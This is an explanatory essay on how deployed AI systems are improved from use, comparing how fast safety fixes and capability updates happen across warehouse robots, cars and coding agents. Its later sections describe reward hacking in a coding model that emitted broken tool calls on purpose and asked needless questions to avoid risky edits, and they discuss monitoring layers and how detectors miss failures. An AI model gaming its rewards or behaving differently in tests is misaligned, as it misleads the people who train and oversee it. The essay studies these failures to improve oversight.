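# Learning from Failures of Deployed AI: Does Safety Improve as Fast as Capability?

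## What deployment can teach and how to time the lessons

An AI system is deployed when it leaves testing and starts doing real work, such as moving goods in a warehouse, driving a car or answering customers. Its developer can use records of that work to build a better version. Some changes make the system more capable, so that it does its task better, faster or more cheaply. Others make it safer by removing the cause of a failure that hurt someone or nearly did. Aviation, nuclear power and health care have become safer by studying their failures. This practice is still new in AI, and it may not improve safety as fast as the same deployments improve capability.

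The same log can help improve both a robot's capability and its safety. In an invented case, a wheeled robot is carrying a shelf down a warehouse aisle when a worker crouches to pick up a dropped box. The robot brakes half a second late and stops a hand's breadth from the worker's shoulder, partly because the worker leans away. It logs its laser scans, its wheel speed, when its software recognised a person and when it applied the brakes. By pooling this log with thousands of others, a routing engineer can learn that people often block the aisle at ten in the morning, and can save a few seconds a trip by sending the robots another way. A safety engineer can use the log to find out why the software recognises crouching people late, but somebody has to notice this particular incident, keep the record and trace the cause to prevent an injury.

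Such logs are telemetry, which is data that a deployed system records about its own operation and sends to its operator or developer. A software agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer. Its counterpart to telemetry is a trace, the ordered record of what the agent read, decided and did in one task. Capability data are records of ordinary use that help a system do its task better, faster or more cheaply. The capability loop is the path from ordinary use to an updated system that does its task better, and the safety loop is the path from a failure to a change that prevents it from happening again.

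### Harm, near harm and hazard

An incident here is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is the condition that makes such events possible, in this case software that is slow to recognise crouching people. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add a stage between the hazard and the event called a situation, in which the outside world is exposed to the hazard but nothing has happened yet. The slow software is only a hazard while the robot sits in its charging dock, and a situation begins when the robot drives into an aisle where people crouch.

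Some lessons come from how people misuse a system rather than from malfunctions. A misuse pattern is a recurring way people use a system to do harm, visible across several users or sessions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a state that runs a hacking operation through several accounts with one AI provider. Each account may look harmless on its own.

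Wei and Heim found no consensus on the definition of "incident" as of July 2025, and there is still none. The main disagreement is over whether to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body that drafts policy standards. Under this definition, an incident must involve actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD classifies near misses separately as "AI hazards", a category that covers any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures run by a non-profit organisation, includes some near misses as incidents. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026),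 accept an "alleged harm or near harm event" as an incident, but they count near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome.

Small changes to the warehouse scene can change how it is classified. Suppose a colleague sees the robot coming and cuts its power. This is near harm under the database's definitions, and therefore an incident, but the OECD would class it as a hazard. Now suppose the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Atherton and McGregor would usually not count that even as near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked. Under the OECD wording it could still be a hazard. (In the original scene, the brakes and the worker's own movement both helped, so an editor would have to judge which of them prevented the injury.) Finally, suppose no worker was ever near the robot and a test engineer found the slow recognition on a closed track.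 The OECD's hazard category can include this too, along with near misses. By default, the database does not record failures confined to testing as incidents; at most the flaw would enter as an "issue", its term for a harm that has yet to occur.

So a count of OECD hazards mixes events with standing flaws, and a count of database incidents mixes actual harm with near misses. Even with the records in hand, it can be hard to tell whether harm occurred. In one set of 100 annotated cases, the AI Incident Database lists 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. Standards bodies also differ on whether an incident requires harm. NIST's working definition of an "AI-induced incident" does require it. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a draft international standard that covers any event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses, although the draft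 grew out of the OECD's reporting framework. Laws make further distinctions and attach deadlines to them.

It would be a mistake not to learn from near misses. *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013), a study of workplace safety in the Netherlands, starts from the view that similar failures precede accidents and near misses, and that only the defences and recoveries in between determine which one occurs. If that holds for the robot, a miss by a hand's breadth can teach nearly the same lesson as a broken shoulder, with much less harm.

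### The safety loop as a series of dates

Measuring how long a safety lesson takes requires recording seven dates. The intervals below are invented and assume a fleet of 200 robots, each running 16 hours a day.

| Step | Event that sets the date | Days since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The robot brakes late | – |
| Detection | A person or a monitor flags the event as a failure | 5 |
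| Report | The record reaches someone who can act on the cause, here the robot's maker | 2 |
| Diagnosis | Investigators can name the cause and reproduce the failure | 21 |
| Fix | A changed version passes a test built from the failure | 10 |
| Release | The changed version runs on the robots in service | 14 |
| Proof | Evidence from use shows that the fix works | 90 |

If the dates are $t_0$ to $t_6$, loop time to release is $t_5-t_0$, here 52 days, and loop time to proof is $t_6-t_0$, here 142 days. Each is the sum of the intervals between successive dates, and those intervals show where the time went. In this example, halving the time for diagnosis would shorten the loop to release by a fifth, but the loop to proof by only about 7 per cent.

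A temporary measure, such as a speed limit in busy aisles, protects workers at once but does not count as the fix, because the cause is still there. The fix is dated from when the system passes a regression test, which engineers build from a past failure and run on every later version. Passing the test does not show that the fix works among real workers, so the date of that proof is recorded separately.

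Dating the start of the loop takes as much care as dating its end. Atherton and McGregor prefer to date an incident by the day of the harmful event, then by the day harm first occurred in a longer episode. Failing those, they use the date of a lawsuit or first public report, and as a last resort the publication date. This order is sensible for an archive, but when the dates are used for timing, every fallback sets the start too late and makes the loop look shorter than it was.

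Common reporting forms do not collect enough dates for this calculation. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the OECD's framework, which has 29 criteria. The only date among them is that of the first known occurrence, and it is optional. Another optional field covers the actions taken, but not when they were taken. The European Commission's template is better, with start, end and detection dates. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the template leaves "end date" undefined, so one company may enter the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped. An outsider could work out the detection delay from such a form, but not much else. The other dates, if they exist, are in the company's own files.

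### Three meanings of "faster"

When people say that a company learns fast, they may mean that its loop time is short, that it gets many usable lessons from a given amount of use, or that it acts on a large share of those lessons. A usable lesson is a failure whose record is complete enough for someone to find the cause. Exposure is the amount of use, counted in hours, miles or tasks.

These measures can point in opposite directions. Imagine two warehouse operators, each with a million robot-hours behind it and equally serious failures.

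| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable lessons per million robot-hours | 10 | 100 |
| Share acted on | 90% | 50% |
| Typical loop time to release | 20 days | 60 days |
| Causes removed | 9 | 50 |

Operator B has removed more than five times as many causes of harm as Operator A, although A has the shorter loop and acts on a larger share of its lessons. The number removed is the product of exposure, lessons per unit of exposure and the share of lessons acted on, so loop time does not affect it. Loop time determines how long people stay exposed to each hazard before it is removed. The fleet of 200 robots runs 3,200 hours a day, so a loop of 52 days to release means 166,400 robot-hours with the slow software still in service.

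Lessons per unit of exposure is the easiest of the three to misread. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, and warn that a raw incident count combines how readily people report, how much the system is used, and how often it does harm per unit of use. Dividing by exposure adjusts for the amount of use, but it does not separate the reporting rate from the harm rate. Operator A may have found ten lessons because its robots seldom fail, or because its workers have stopped reporting close calls. The figure is meaningful only alongside an independent estimate of how many failures there were, and that estimate is weakest for near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, and that no widely adopted equivalent exists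 for AI.

Drupsteen and colleagues offer a model from older industries for estimating the share of lessons that organisations act on. They group 11 learning steps into four stages: investigating, planning, intervening and evaluating. Each stage depends on the one before, so they multiply together the proportions of each stage that an organisation performs correctly. If it gets each stage right 80 per cent of the time, it achieves only $0.8^4$, or about 41 per cent, of the learning potential, even though no single department need look bad. Their survey of 303 Dutch safety professionals in seven sectors found the greatest weakness in evaluation, where an organisation should check whether it carried out the planned action and, separately, whether the action worked. These are professionals' opinions of their own employers, from before the present wave of AI, so the exact percentages matter less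 than where the losses are concentrated.

A company's average loop time can be misleading because it leaves out the lessons the company drops, which never get a release date. A company that fixes easy failures in a week and abandons the hard ones will report an excellent average. To interpret that average, readers also need to know how many cases are still open and how old they are.

### Two loops, one finishing line

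A comparison of the capability and safety loops is fair only if both are timed to the same kind of event. Suppose a developer can turn a day's use into a new model version within five hours, but takes 52 days to release a safety fix and 142 days to prove that the fix works. The five hours correspond to the 52 days, since both end with a release. The 142 days correspond to the time the developer needs to confirm that the new version does its task better.

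That second comparison matters because a better route is much easier to confirm than a fix for a rare failure. Every trip provides a travel time, so an improvement in routing is visible within days. The evidence that a rare failure has been fixed is that it stops happening. If the late braking occurs once in 100,000 robot-hours, the fleet would see it about once a month without any fix, so one month without it after the release would be little evidence that the fix worked. Over the 90 days in the example, the old software would be expected to produce about three recurrences, so their absence starts to count as evidence. Measuring only the time to release would miss this difference, so both comparisons are needed to describe a developer.

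The starting points should also match. A capability update usually draws on thousands of records rather than one event, so its timing should start at the date of a typical record in the batch. Starting when training begins would leave out the weeks the data spent in storage.

### When a safer robot is also a better robot

All of this assumes that we can tell safety changes from capability changes, which is open to serious objection. A robot that avoids collisions is also a better robot, because it drops fewer shelves and spends less time waiting for someone to restart it. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) makes the related point that companies need to catalogue accidents and malfunctions to make better products. If so, safety and capability may improve through the same loop, and it would make no sense to ask which improves faster.

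The objection is right about many changes, but not all, because the two aims sometimes conflict. A route that passes closer to people saves time but raises the risk, while a lower speed limit near workers reduces the risk but takes more time. A company that treated both aims as one could not tell which it was giving up. Even when a change serves both, the company may have measured only one of the effects.

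A usable rule is therefore to classify a change by what the team intended and how it tested the result, regardless of side benefits. A change is a safety change if it meets two conditions. First, the team wrote down beforehand which incident, near miss, hazard or misuse pattern the change was meant to address. Second, the release test measured that harm, and a version that failed would have been kept out of service however well it did its task. Retraining the robot on crouching figures, with a regression test from the aisle, qualifies even if it also reduces needless stops. Rerouting the robot around the busy aisle to save time is a capability change, although it may well prevent a collision. If a team states both purposes and tests for both, the change belongs in both loops, with a separate date of proof for each.

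The rule fails in some cases because companies write their own statements of purpose and can label a fix as they like. They may overuse the word "safety", but McGregor also describes a pressure to avoid it, because safety data can bear on product liability. A lawyer may prefer to have a braking fix recorded as a "performance" improvement. Requiring a test limits mislabeling but doesn't prevent it, because the company also chooses the tests.

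General upgrades cause a different error. Suppose a developer installs a stronger vision model to speed up picking, and collisions fall by half. Fewer people get hurt, but none of the improvement counts toward the safety loop under the rule. The rule measures deliberate learning from failures, so injuries per hour are a better measure of whether the warehouse has become safer.

Safety and capability cannot be separated in systems whose only task is to prevent harm. A camera that warns drowsy drivers, for example, has no capability apart from its contribution to safety. Each improvement in its detection rate meets both conditions, and there is no second loop to time it against.

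## How use of a system improves its capability

Capability loops can be short for coding assistants. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can turn its users' reactions into a new version of its coding model, Composer, in about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. The rewards are based on the reactions of people using the editor for their own work.

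### Five hours from reaction to release

The loop starts when Cursor deploys a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Software in the editor records how users respond to it. A summary by ZenML, a machine-learning software company, lists signals that Cursor's team has discussed: whether a user accepts an edit, whether the code is still there later, whether the user switches to another model, and whether they leave the product. Cursor's servers gather billions of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) and convert the responses into rewards. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Cursor tests the new checkpoint, including on its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint and starts again.

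Users' feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit, so a complaint in the morning can affect the model that the same person uses that evening. At a rate of one checkpoint about every five hours, Cursor could release about 250 in the 52 days that the hypothetical warehouse needed to release its braking fix.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, and the live loop makes up for their lack of real users, who are harder to simulate than a computer. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and that it then tries tricks to raise its reward there.

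The method needs fresh data as well as real data. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$, $R(a)$ is the reward, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)$ is the change in the weights that makes the action more likely. The average runs over actions of the current model. Logs from an older version give the wrong average. Suppose the older version asked too few clarifying questions, and users rewarded it whenever it did ask. Training on those logs makes questions more common, and goes on doing so after the model has begun to ask too many, because the logs contain nobody who is tired of questions. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of overshooting as a reason to keep the data "on-policy",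 meaning that the model in training is the one that produced the data. The short cycle is therefore part of what makes the method work.

To measure the gain for Composer 1.5, Cursor ran an A/B test, which serves two versions to different users and compares the results. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response delay fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long the test ran or how many checkpoints separated the two versions, so readers can't convert these figures into a gain per five-hour cycle. Many individual checkpoints may make no visible difference.

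The five hours also exclude the time needed to show that a version is better, but a popular editor quickly collects enough edits to show this. A common rule of thumb for the number of edits needed in each group is $16p(1-p)/\delta^2$, where $p$ is the share of edits that users keep and $\delta$ is the change to detect. If users keep 80 per cent of edits, detecting a relative rise of 2.28 per cent ($\delta \approx 0.018$) takes about 7,700 edits per group. The real number would be higher, because one person's edits resemble each other.

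### Amazon's traffic forecasts

Warehouse robots produce training data as they move. DeepFleet is Amazon's family of models for predicting how robots will move around a warehouse floor. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes training them on production data from hundreds of thousands of robots, including each robot's position, heading, goal and load status. The models predict what the robots will do next from their recent history, and the correct answer is already in the log because it records what the robots did.

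Amazon built four model designs, which differ mainly in how they represent the floor. It tested how well each model forecast 60 seconds of movement, using seven days of data from seven floors that it had kept out of training.

| Design | How it represents the floor | Parameters (adjustable weights) | Training data, robot-hours | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | One robot and what is nearest to it | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
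| Robot-floor | Each robot together with the whole floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The floor as a picture, one pixel per location | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of linked locations | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

Congestion error is the relative error in the share of time that robots spend held up by other robots. The picture-based design failed, while the two designs built around local interactions did well for their size. When Amazon scaled those two up, larger models made better use of the available data.

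Amazon is unlikely to run out of navigation data. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* puts the company's stock at billions of hours. A million robots running at once would generate the robot-centric model's five million robot-hours in five hours.

The benefit to the business is less clear. When Amazon announced DeepFleet in mid-2025, it said the model would improve the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. Amazon Science later described a 10 per cent gain in efficiency as something DeepFleet could already deliver. Neither account gives a baseline, a list of sites or a test period, and the research paper measures forecast accuracy, not travel time. Amazon Science also says that DeepFleet already helps to assign tasks, but later in the same article it describes task assignment as a longer-term goal, to follow congestion forecasting. The 10 per cent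 figure is therefore better evidence of what Amazon expects from the data than of how fast the company learns from it.

None of these accounts gives a retraining interval, but the paper estimates that training a graph-floor model with a billion parameters would take a few weeks on a small computing cluster, far longer than five hours. *Amazon ma już milion robotów* (Łysoń, 2026) reported in October that Amazon now wants to use the experience of its million robots to teach others.

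### Robots that retrain on their own work

Some factory robots update much faster than Cursor. NVIDIA describes a system from Workr Labs for factories that switch often between products. If the robot's vision software misses a part in a bin, an operator taps the part on a tablet. The correction joins the training set at once, and an improved model is ready within minutes. The task is narrow, since the model only has to recognise the parts at one site.

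Teaching robots to handle objects takes more data, which a fleet can supply. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that train one shared policy, the model that chooses their actions. People first teach the policy through demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practise on their own, while operators mark each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene.

The policy imitates only successful attempts, but the training method, unusually, uses failed attempts to select which successes to emphasise. When an attempt fails, software takes up to three seconds of camera and joint data from shortly before the end and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It typically picks the ten closest matches and makes training draw on them more often.

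Each robot produces a labelled attempt about every four minutes, so the fleet produces about 1,400 an hour. On a phone-packaging task, failures fell from 25 to 2 in 120 trials, raising the success rate from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. The robots tested had not contributed training data.

Nobody had to find out why those 25 attempts failed, which is a great advantage for capability because diagnosis takes three weeks of the 52 days in the warehouse example. But the method works only if some robot has already handled a similar moment successfully. If every robot in the fleet recognises crouching people late, there is no good example to retrieve.

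*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 two-armed robots at the Chinese company AgiBot that learned eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. A single shared policy reached an average success rate of 95 per cent, and the online part of the training typically needed only a few hours of real-world interaction. Adaptation is slower with earlier methods that collect a batch of data, train on it and then redeploy, because the policy stays the same while the robots gather the next batch.

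Chef Robotics' *Building a General-Purpose Physical AI System for Food Manipulation (Part 3)* (2026) describes a single retraining cycle in which the company added 56 of its robot's own successful burger assemblies to 1,249 human demonstrations. The success rate rose from 75 per cent (5 failures in 20 trials) to 91.3 per cent (7 failures in 80). If retraining had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 6 times in 100. An improvement is plausible given what the larger fleets achieved, but its size is uncertain.

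### Why capability data is plentiful

Nearly every task in these systems yields a usable record, whether it goes well or badly. In the invented warehouse, robots brake late once in every 100,000 robot-hours. If a trip takes four minutes, they make 1.5 million trips for each late braking. The routing engineer can learn something from every one of those trips, but only one contains the failure that the safety engineer needs.

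The labels also take little human effort to produce. DeepFleet's label is the robot's next move. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, trained a vision model on 20 million unlabelled images from commercial operation by having it reconstruct one camera's view from another's, so the images themselves supplied the labels. Cursor's users supply labels by keeping or deleting code, which they would do anyway. People do label the 96-robot fleet's data, but they make only one yes-or-no judgement per attempt.

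Customers will also pay for these improvements. Nomagic, a Polish-American maker of warehouse robots, trains its models on records from customers' robots, which make two million successful picks a month for the fashion platform Zalando alone. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, the company aimed its new model at the most common situations in which a robot gets stuck and calls for help. The model roughly halved such calls at its first customer, a Swiss online retailer. Nomagic's chief scientist, Markus Wulfmeier, told Kahn that automation often stops making financial sense if a robot needs a person even once an hour. A manager can therefore compare the money saved by avoiding calls with the cost of retraining, but the financial value of a prevented injury is much harder to calculate.

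### What slows the loop down

Data from use can be plentiful but unreliable. Jackson and colleagues call their training objective noisy even when the data are fresh, and they need large batches to see progress. Whether people keep code is a poor measure of its quality, because they delete good code when their plans change and keep bad code they haven't read. Explicit ratings don't solve this. According to ZenML's summary, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons overrepresent people who like pressing them and may not reflect whether the task succeeded, a problem that Cursor's team connected with OpenAI's sycophantic update of ChatGPT.

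Longer tasks will also slow the feedback loop, because a five-hour cycle ends before the outcome of a day-long task is known. Cursor expects agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer, though Jackson and colleagues expect it to be clearer, since the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of one edit.

In robotics, how much use improves a system depends largely on how far the company has moved to learned models. Kahn writes that traditional control software often needed weeks or months of on-site programming to perform one task well. Nomagic still uses its older software alongside the new model to catch errors and enforce safety, because the model alone does not reach the 99.9 per cent reliability that warehouses demand. Its executives expect stronger models to make parts of that software unnecessary over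 time.

Many companies can't run such a loop. Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in TechTarget's *Amazon foundation model for robots shows what's possible* that even large manufacturers and distributors may lack data on Amazon's scale. Others have the data but will not let an outside developer train on it.

Systems improve through use at different speeds, so safety has no single speed to match. Developers of a coding product with many users can release an improvement the same day, and a simple vision model can improve within minutes. A robot fleet can learn a task in hours if people stand by to reset the scene, while training alone may take weeks for a large traffic model.

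### How Composer learned to avoid bad marks

A fast loop can also teach a model reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises its reward without doing what its developers wanted. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer.

One involved tool calls, the commands by which the model reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally threw out training examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer began to emit broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in five, and a success scores +1 and a failure −1. The average score is −0.6, so training makes honest attempts less likely. A broken call loses no points because it is left out of the data. Since the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, making honest attempts less likely raises the probability of the alternatives,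 including the broken call, even if broken calls are never rewarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

The other case was subtler, because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so code it did not write could not cost it anything. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but owing to a quirk in the reward, more questions never became a disadvantage. Left alone, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Monitoring caught the trend, and Cursor changed the reward to stabilise it. (Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the broken calls.)

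### Would the same loop find safety faults?

Jackson and colleagues draw an optimistic lesson from these cases. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and won't put up with cheating, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. This view has some merit, because the team found two flaws, traced them to a cause and removed them, as a safety loop must. A company that can test and release a checkpoint in five hours could also release a safety fix just as quickly, if it had a regression test to run.

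But both flaws were easy to catch because they got in the way of what users wanted, and at least the unnecessary questions were common enough to change an average that Cursor already monitored. If we classify a change by its purpose and its test, the repairs were also capability changes, since they protected the quality of the product. The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues themselves state. Even if it does, users may want something that harms other people, or not know that harm has occurred.

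Apart from the broken tool call, the cases below are invented.

| Fault in a coding agent | Likely response of the user within an hour | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| It emits a broken tool call | Tries again or complains | Penalty, since Cursor's fix |
| It deletes a customer database, once in a million tasks | Complains bitterly | Penalty, but lost among the other examples |
| It writes working code with a security hole | Keeps the code | Reward |
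| It nearly deletes a database, but a permission setting stops it | Gets the task done another way and is satisfied | Reward |
| It writes a working attack tool for a criminal | Keeps the code | Reward |

A faster loop makes the last three faults worse, because each cycle strengthens whatever satisfied the user. The deleted database is a different problem. The feedback is correctly negative, but somebody has to pick that record out of the stream and treat it as more than a single low score. Cursor's tests before release could catch any of these faults, but only if somebody had thought to write a test for it.

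The robot systems also fail to record some safety problems. Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 when a task succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a robot that serves the tea after nearly hitting a bystander gets the same reward as one that kept its distance. DeepFleet's record of a robot has no field for a person standing nearby. That is reasonable for forecasting traffic, but such data cannot reveal a near miss with a worker.

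Some loops also discard the records of failures. Chef Robotics keeps only runs in which the robot places all six ingredients correctly on the first try, and warns that training on successes alone can leave the robot less able to cope with rare situations. In the 96-robot fleet, a fault such as a lost connection, a low battery or a joint at its limit interrupted one of the robots every 22 minutes on average. The system restarts that robot's software and discards the recording of the unfinished attempt. This keeps training going, with only 1.3 per cent of robot time lost to faults, but an investigator would need that recording to find out what the robot was doing when it stopped.

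## Noticing failures and misuse in deployed systems

Engineers have to decide what a system should record before they know how it will fail, because a recording that a robot's software has discarded cannot be recovered. The right choice differs between robots, cars and software agents, and no kind of record captures every failure.

### What to record, and what the record misses

A warehouse robot's log should cover its safety functions first. A protective stop is a halt that the robot's safety system triggers automatically, for example when a person comes too close. For each stop, the log should give the time and place, the sensor that triggered it, the robot's speed and load, the software version, and who restarted the robot and how soon. It should also keep a few seconds of sensor data from before the stop, because a count of stops doesn't show whether each was caused by a worker's leg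 or a loose strip of plastic wrap.

A robot can also come dangerously close to someone without stopping at all. To find those cases, the log can compare the distance the robot kept with the distance it needed, which is roughly

$$S = v_h(t_r+t_s)+v_r t_r+b+u$$

Here $v_h$ is the speed at which a person walks towards the robot, $v_r$ is the robot's own speed, $t_r$ is its reaction time, $t_s$ is the time it takes to stop once it starts braking, $b$ is its braking distance and $u$ is an allowance for sensor error. If the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second and the person walks at 1.6, every extra half-second of reaction time adds 1.55 metres to the distance needed. A log that stores the smallest margin on every trip will contain many close calls that led to no stop or complaint.

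The log should also include overrides, because a supervisor who switches off a scanner zone, raises a speed limit or drives the robot by hand changes the risk for everyone nearby. A rise in overrides can mean that workers have lost patience with needless stops.

All these entries depend on the robot detecting people. If the software never recognised the crouching worker, the log shows an empty aisle and a comfortable margin. The log also doesn't show that staff have learned to avoid the aisle, or that someone's back hurts from keeping up with the robot's pace. To learn of these problems, the company needs a fixed camera or a worker willing to speak up.

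Cars produce too much sensor data to upload all of it, so they usually overwrite most of it and upload a short clip when an event such as a collision, hard braking or a driver taking over triggers it. Driverless cars also send remote-assistance requests for advice from a person in a control centre. The useful details are what prompted the request, what the person answered, how long the answer took and what the car then did.

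Both records capture a failure only if the software flags the moment as unusual. If the software misreads a junction with full confidence, the car won't brake hard or request help. There may also be no clip if a cyclist swerves and falls without touching the car, or if an ambulance is held up behind it for a minute. Uploading a random sample of uneventful driving gives engineers some chance of finding errors they did not anticipate, but the chance is small if the error is rare. They should also record the date of every change to the triggers, because a version that saves clips at gentler braking will produce more uploads from the same driving.

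For a software agent, the trace should contain the task, the text the agent read, each tool call with its inputs and result, and the versions of the model and its instructions. It should also record the permissions in force at each step, since deleting a file is routine in one folder and a disaster in another. Sidhu and colleagues list permission changes among the technical details that monitoring should preserve. Kok Tin Gan, co-founder of the security firm NyxLab, similarly says in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) that control increasingly depends on what authority an agent has and which of its actions need approval.

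A trace does not record what happens after the tool replies. If an agent submits a web form and the site returns a thank-you page, the trace shows a completed step regardless of who receives the form. When the model, the application and the servers belong to different companies, each has only part of the record. Investigators also rely heavily on the reasoning that many agents write out as they work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in an assessment of its own agents that this text does not always include everything that led to an action.

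### Four layers of detection

No company can read all of these records to find the failures, so developers of language models check the same activity several times, at different speeds.

A real-time classifier is a filter that scores requests and responses as they pass through the system. It can block a harmful answer before anyone receives it, but it must be fast and use little enough compute to run on everything. It also protects only the traffic that the company routes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* concerns such a gap.

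The classifier's doubtful cases go to slower checks, in which a larger model or a person can read the whole conversation. By then the user may already have received the answer, so these checks often prevent only later harm. Reviewers also periodically examine stored logs in bulk, for as long as the company is allowed to keep them. They can ask questions that nobody had thought of while the system was running.

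None of these methods detects harm that leaves no sign in the system's own records. To find such harm, developers depend on reports from users, employees, researchers and the people affected. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found an explicit reporting channel in six, though the others may have one that they don't describe. A channel for customers is not enough, because some of the people affected, such as the worker in the aisle with a robot, are not the developer's customers.

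Microsoft's records give some idea of how much detection depends on people. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used the company's database of service incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. An "incident" is a fault that led to a ticket, whether or not it harmed anyone. The study selected resolved or mitigated incidents that belonged to a generative AI service or had a word such as "GPT" in the title. It compared these hundreds of thousands of incidents with an equal number from other cloud services.

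| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents raised by monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 incidents raised by monitors | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate (in a unit Microsoft keeps private) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The AI services were young, with 45.9 per cent still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. It is also easier to automatically detect a server that stops replying than a fluent wrong answer, which produces no error message. Users often reported the wrong answers. Engineers mitigated incidents faster when monitors raised them than when people did, partly because the monitors' alerts often included diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide.

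People caught 38.3 per cent of the recorded failures, which is not the same as 38.3 per cent of the harm AI does. Among the high-severity cases that Chen and colleagues examined, about half were slow or degraded service, 35.7 per cent were failed deployments, and only 14.5 per cent involved invalid output, including 3.8 per cent in which a content filter malfunctioned. The 38.3 per cent figure also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, and the data stop in early 2024. The share that people catch could well be higher for harmful output, because the monitors were weakest at detecting it.

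### Why most alerts are false

At Microsoft, about one in nine of the AI incidents that monitors raised was a false alarm. That rate is tolerable, and it is possible because service faults are common. When failures are rare, a much larger share of alarms will be false, even with a good detector.

Take an agent that fails seriously in one task out of 100,000. Its detector catches 95 per cent of these failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of sound tasks (its false-alarm rate). In 100,000 tasks it raises 0.95 true alerts on average, along with about 100 false ones. If $p$ is the failure rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the number of false alarms for each failure found is

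$$\frac{(1-p)f}{ps}=\frac{0.99999\times 0.001}{0.00001\times 0.95}\approx 105$$

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, a reviewer spends nearly 18 hours for each failure found, and someone who has closed 80 false alarms in a row may not check the next alert carefully. The problem is worse in the warehouse, where late braking affects only one four-minute trip in 1.5 million. The same detector would raise nearly 1,600 false alarms there for each case of late braking it found.

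Even raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would reduce the ratio only from 105 to 100, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would reduce it to about 10.

A second, slower check can filter out most false alerts before a person reads them. If it keeps 90 per cent of the true alerts and dismisses 98 per cent of the false ones, a person has to read only about three alerts for each failure found. But the first detector and the second check together catch only 85.5 per cent of failures, compared with 95 per cent for the first detector alone. The developer has to measure the second check's error rates on flagged cases, because these are harder than average and whatever caused the first detector's mistake may cause the second check to make the same one.

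The 95 per cent figure is hard to establish because a missed failure raises no alert. This detector misses one failure in every two million tasks, so a random check of 10,000 unflagged tasks would have about a 1-in-200 chance of including a missed failure. Developers can plant known failures in the stream of tasks and count how many the detector flags, but that tests only the kinds of failure they thought to plant.

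### Misuse by people who adapt

Misuse can change in response to detection, whereas a braking fault stays the same after engineers learn to detect it. A person who loses an account for misuse can open another and reword the request.

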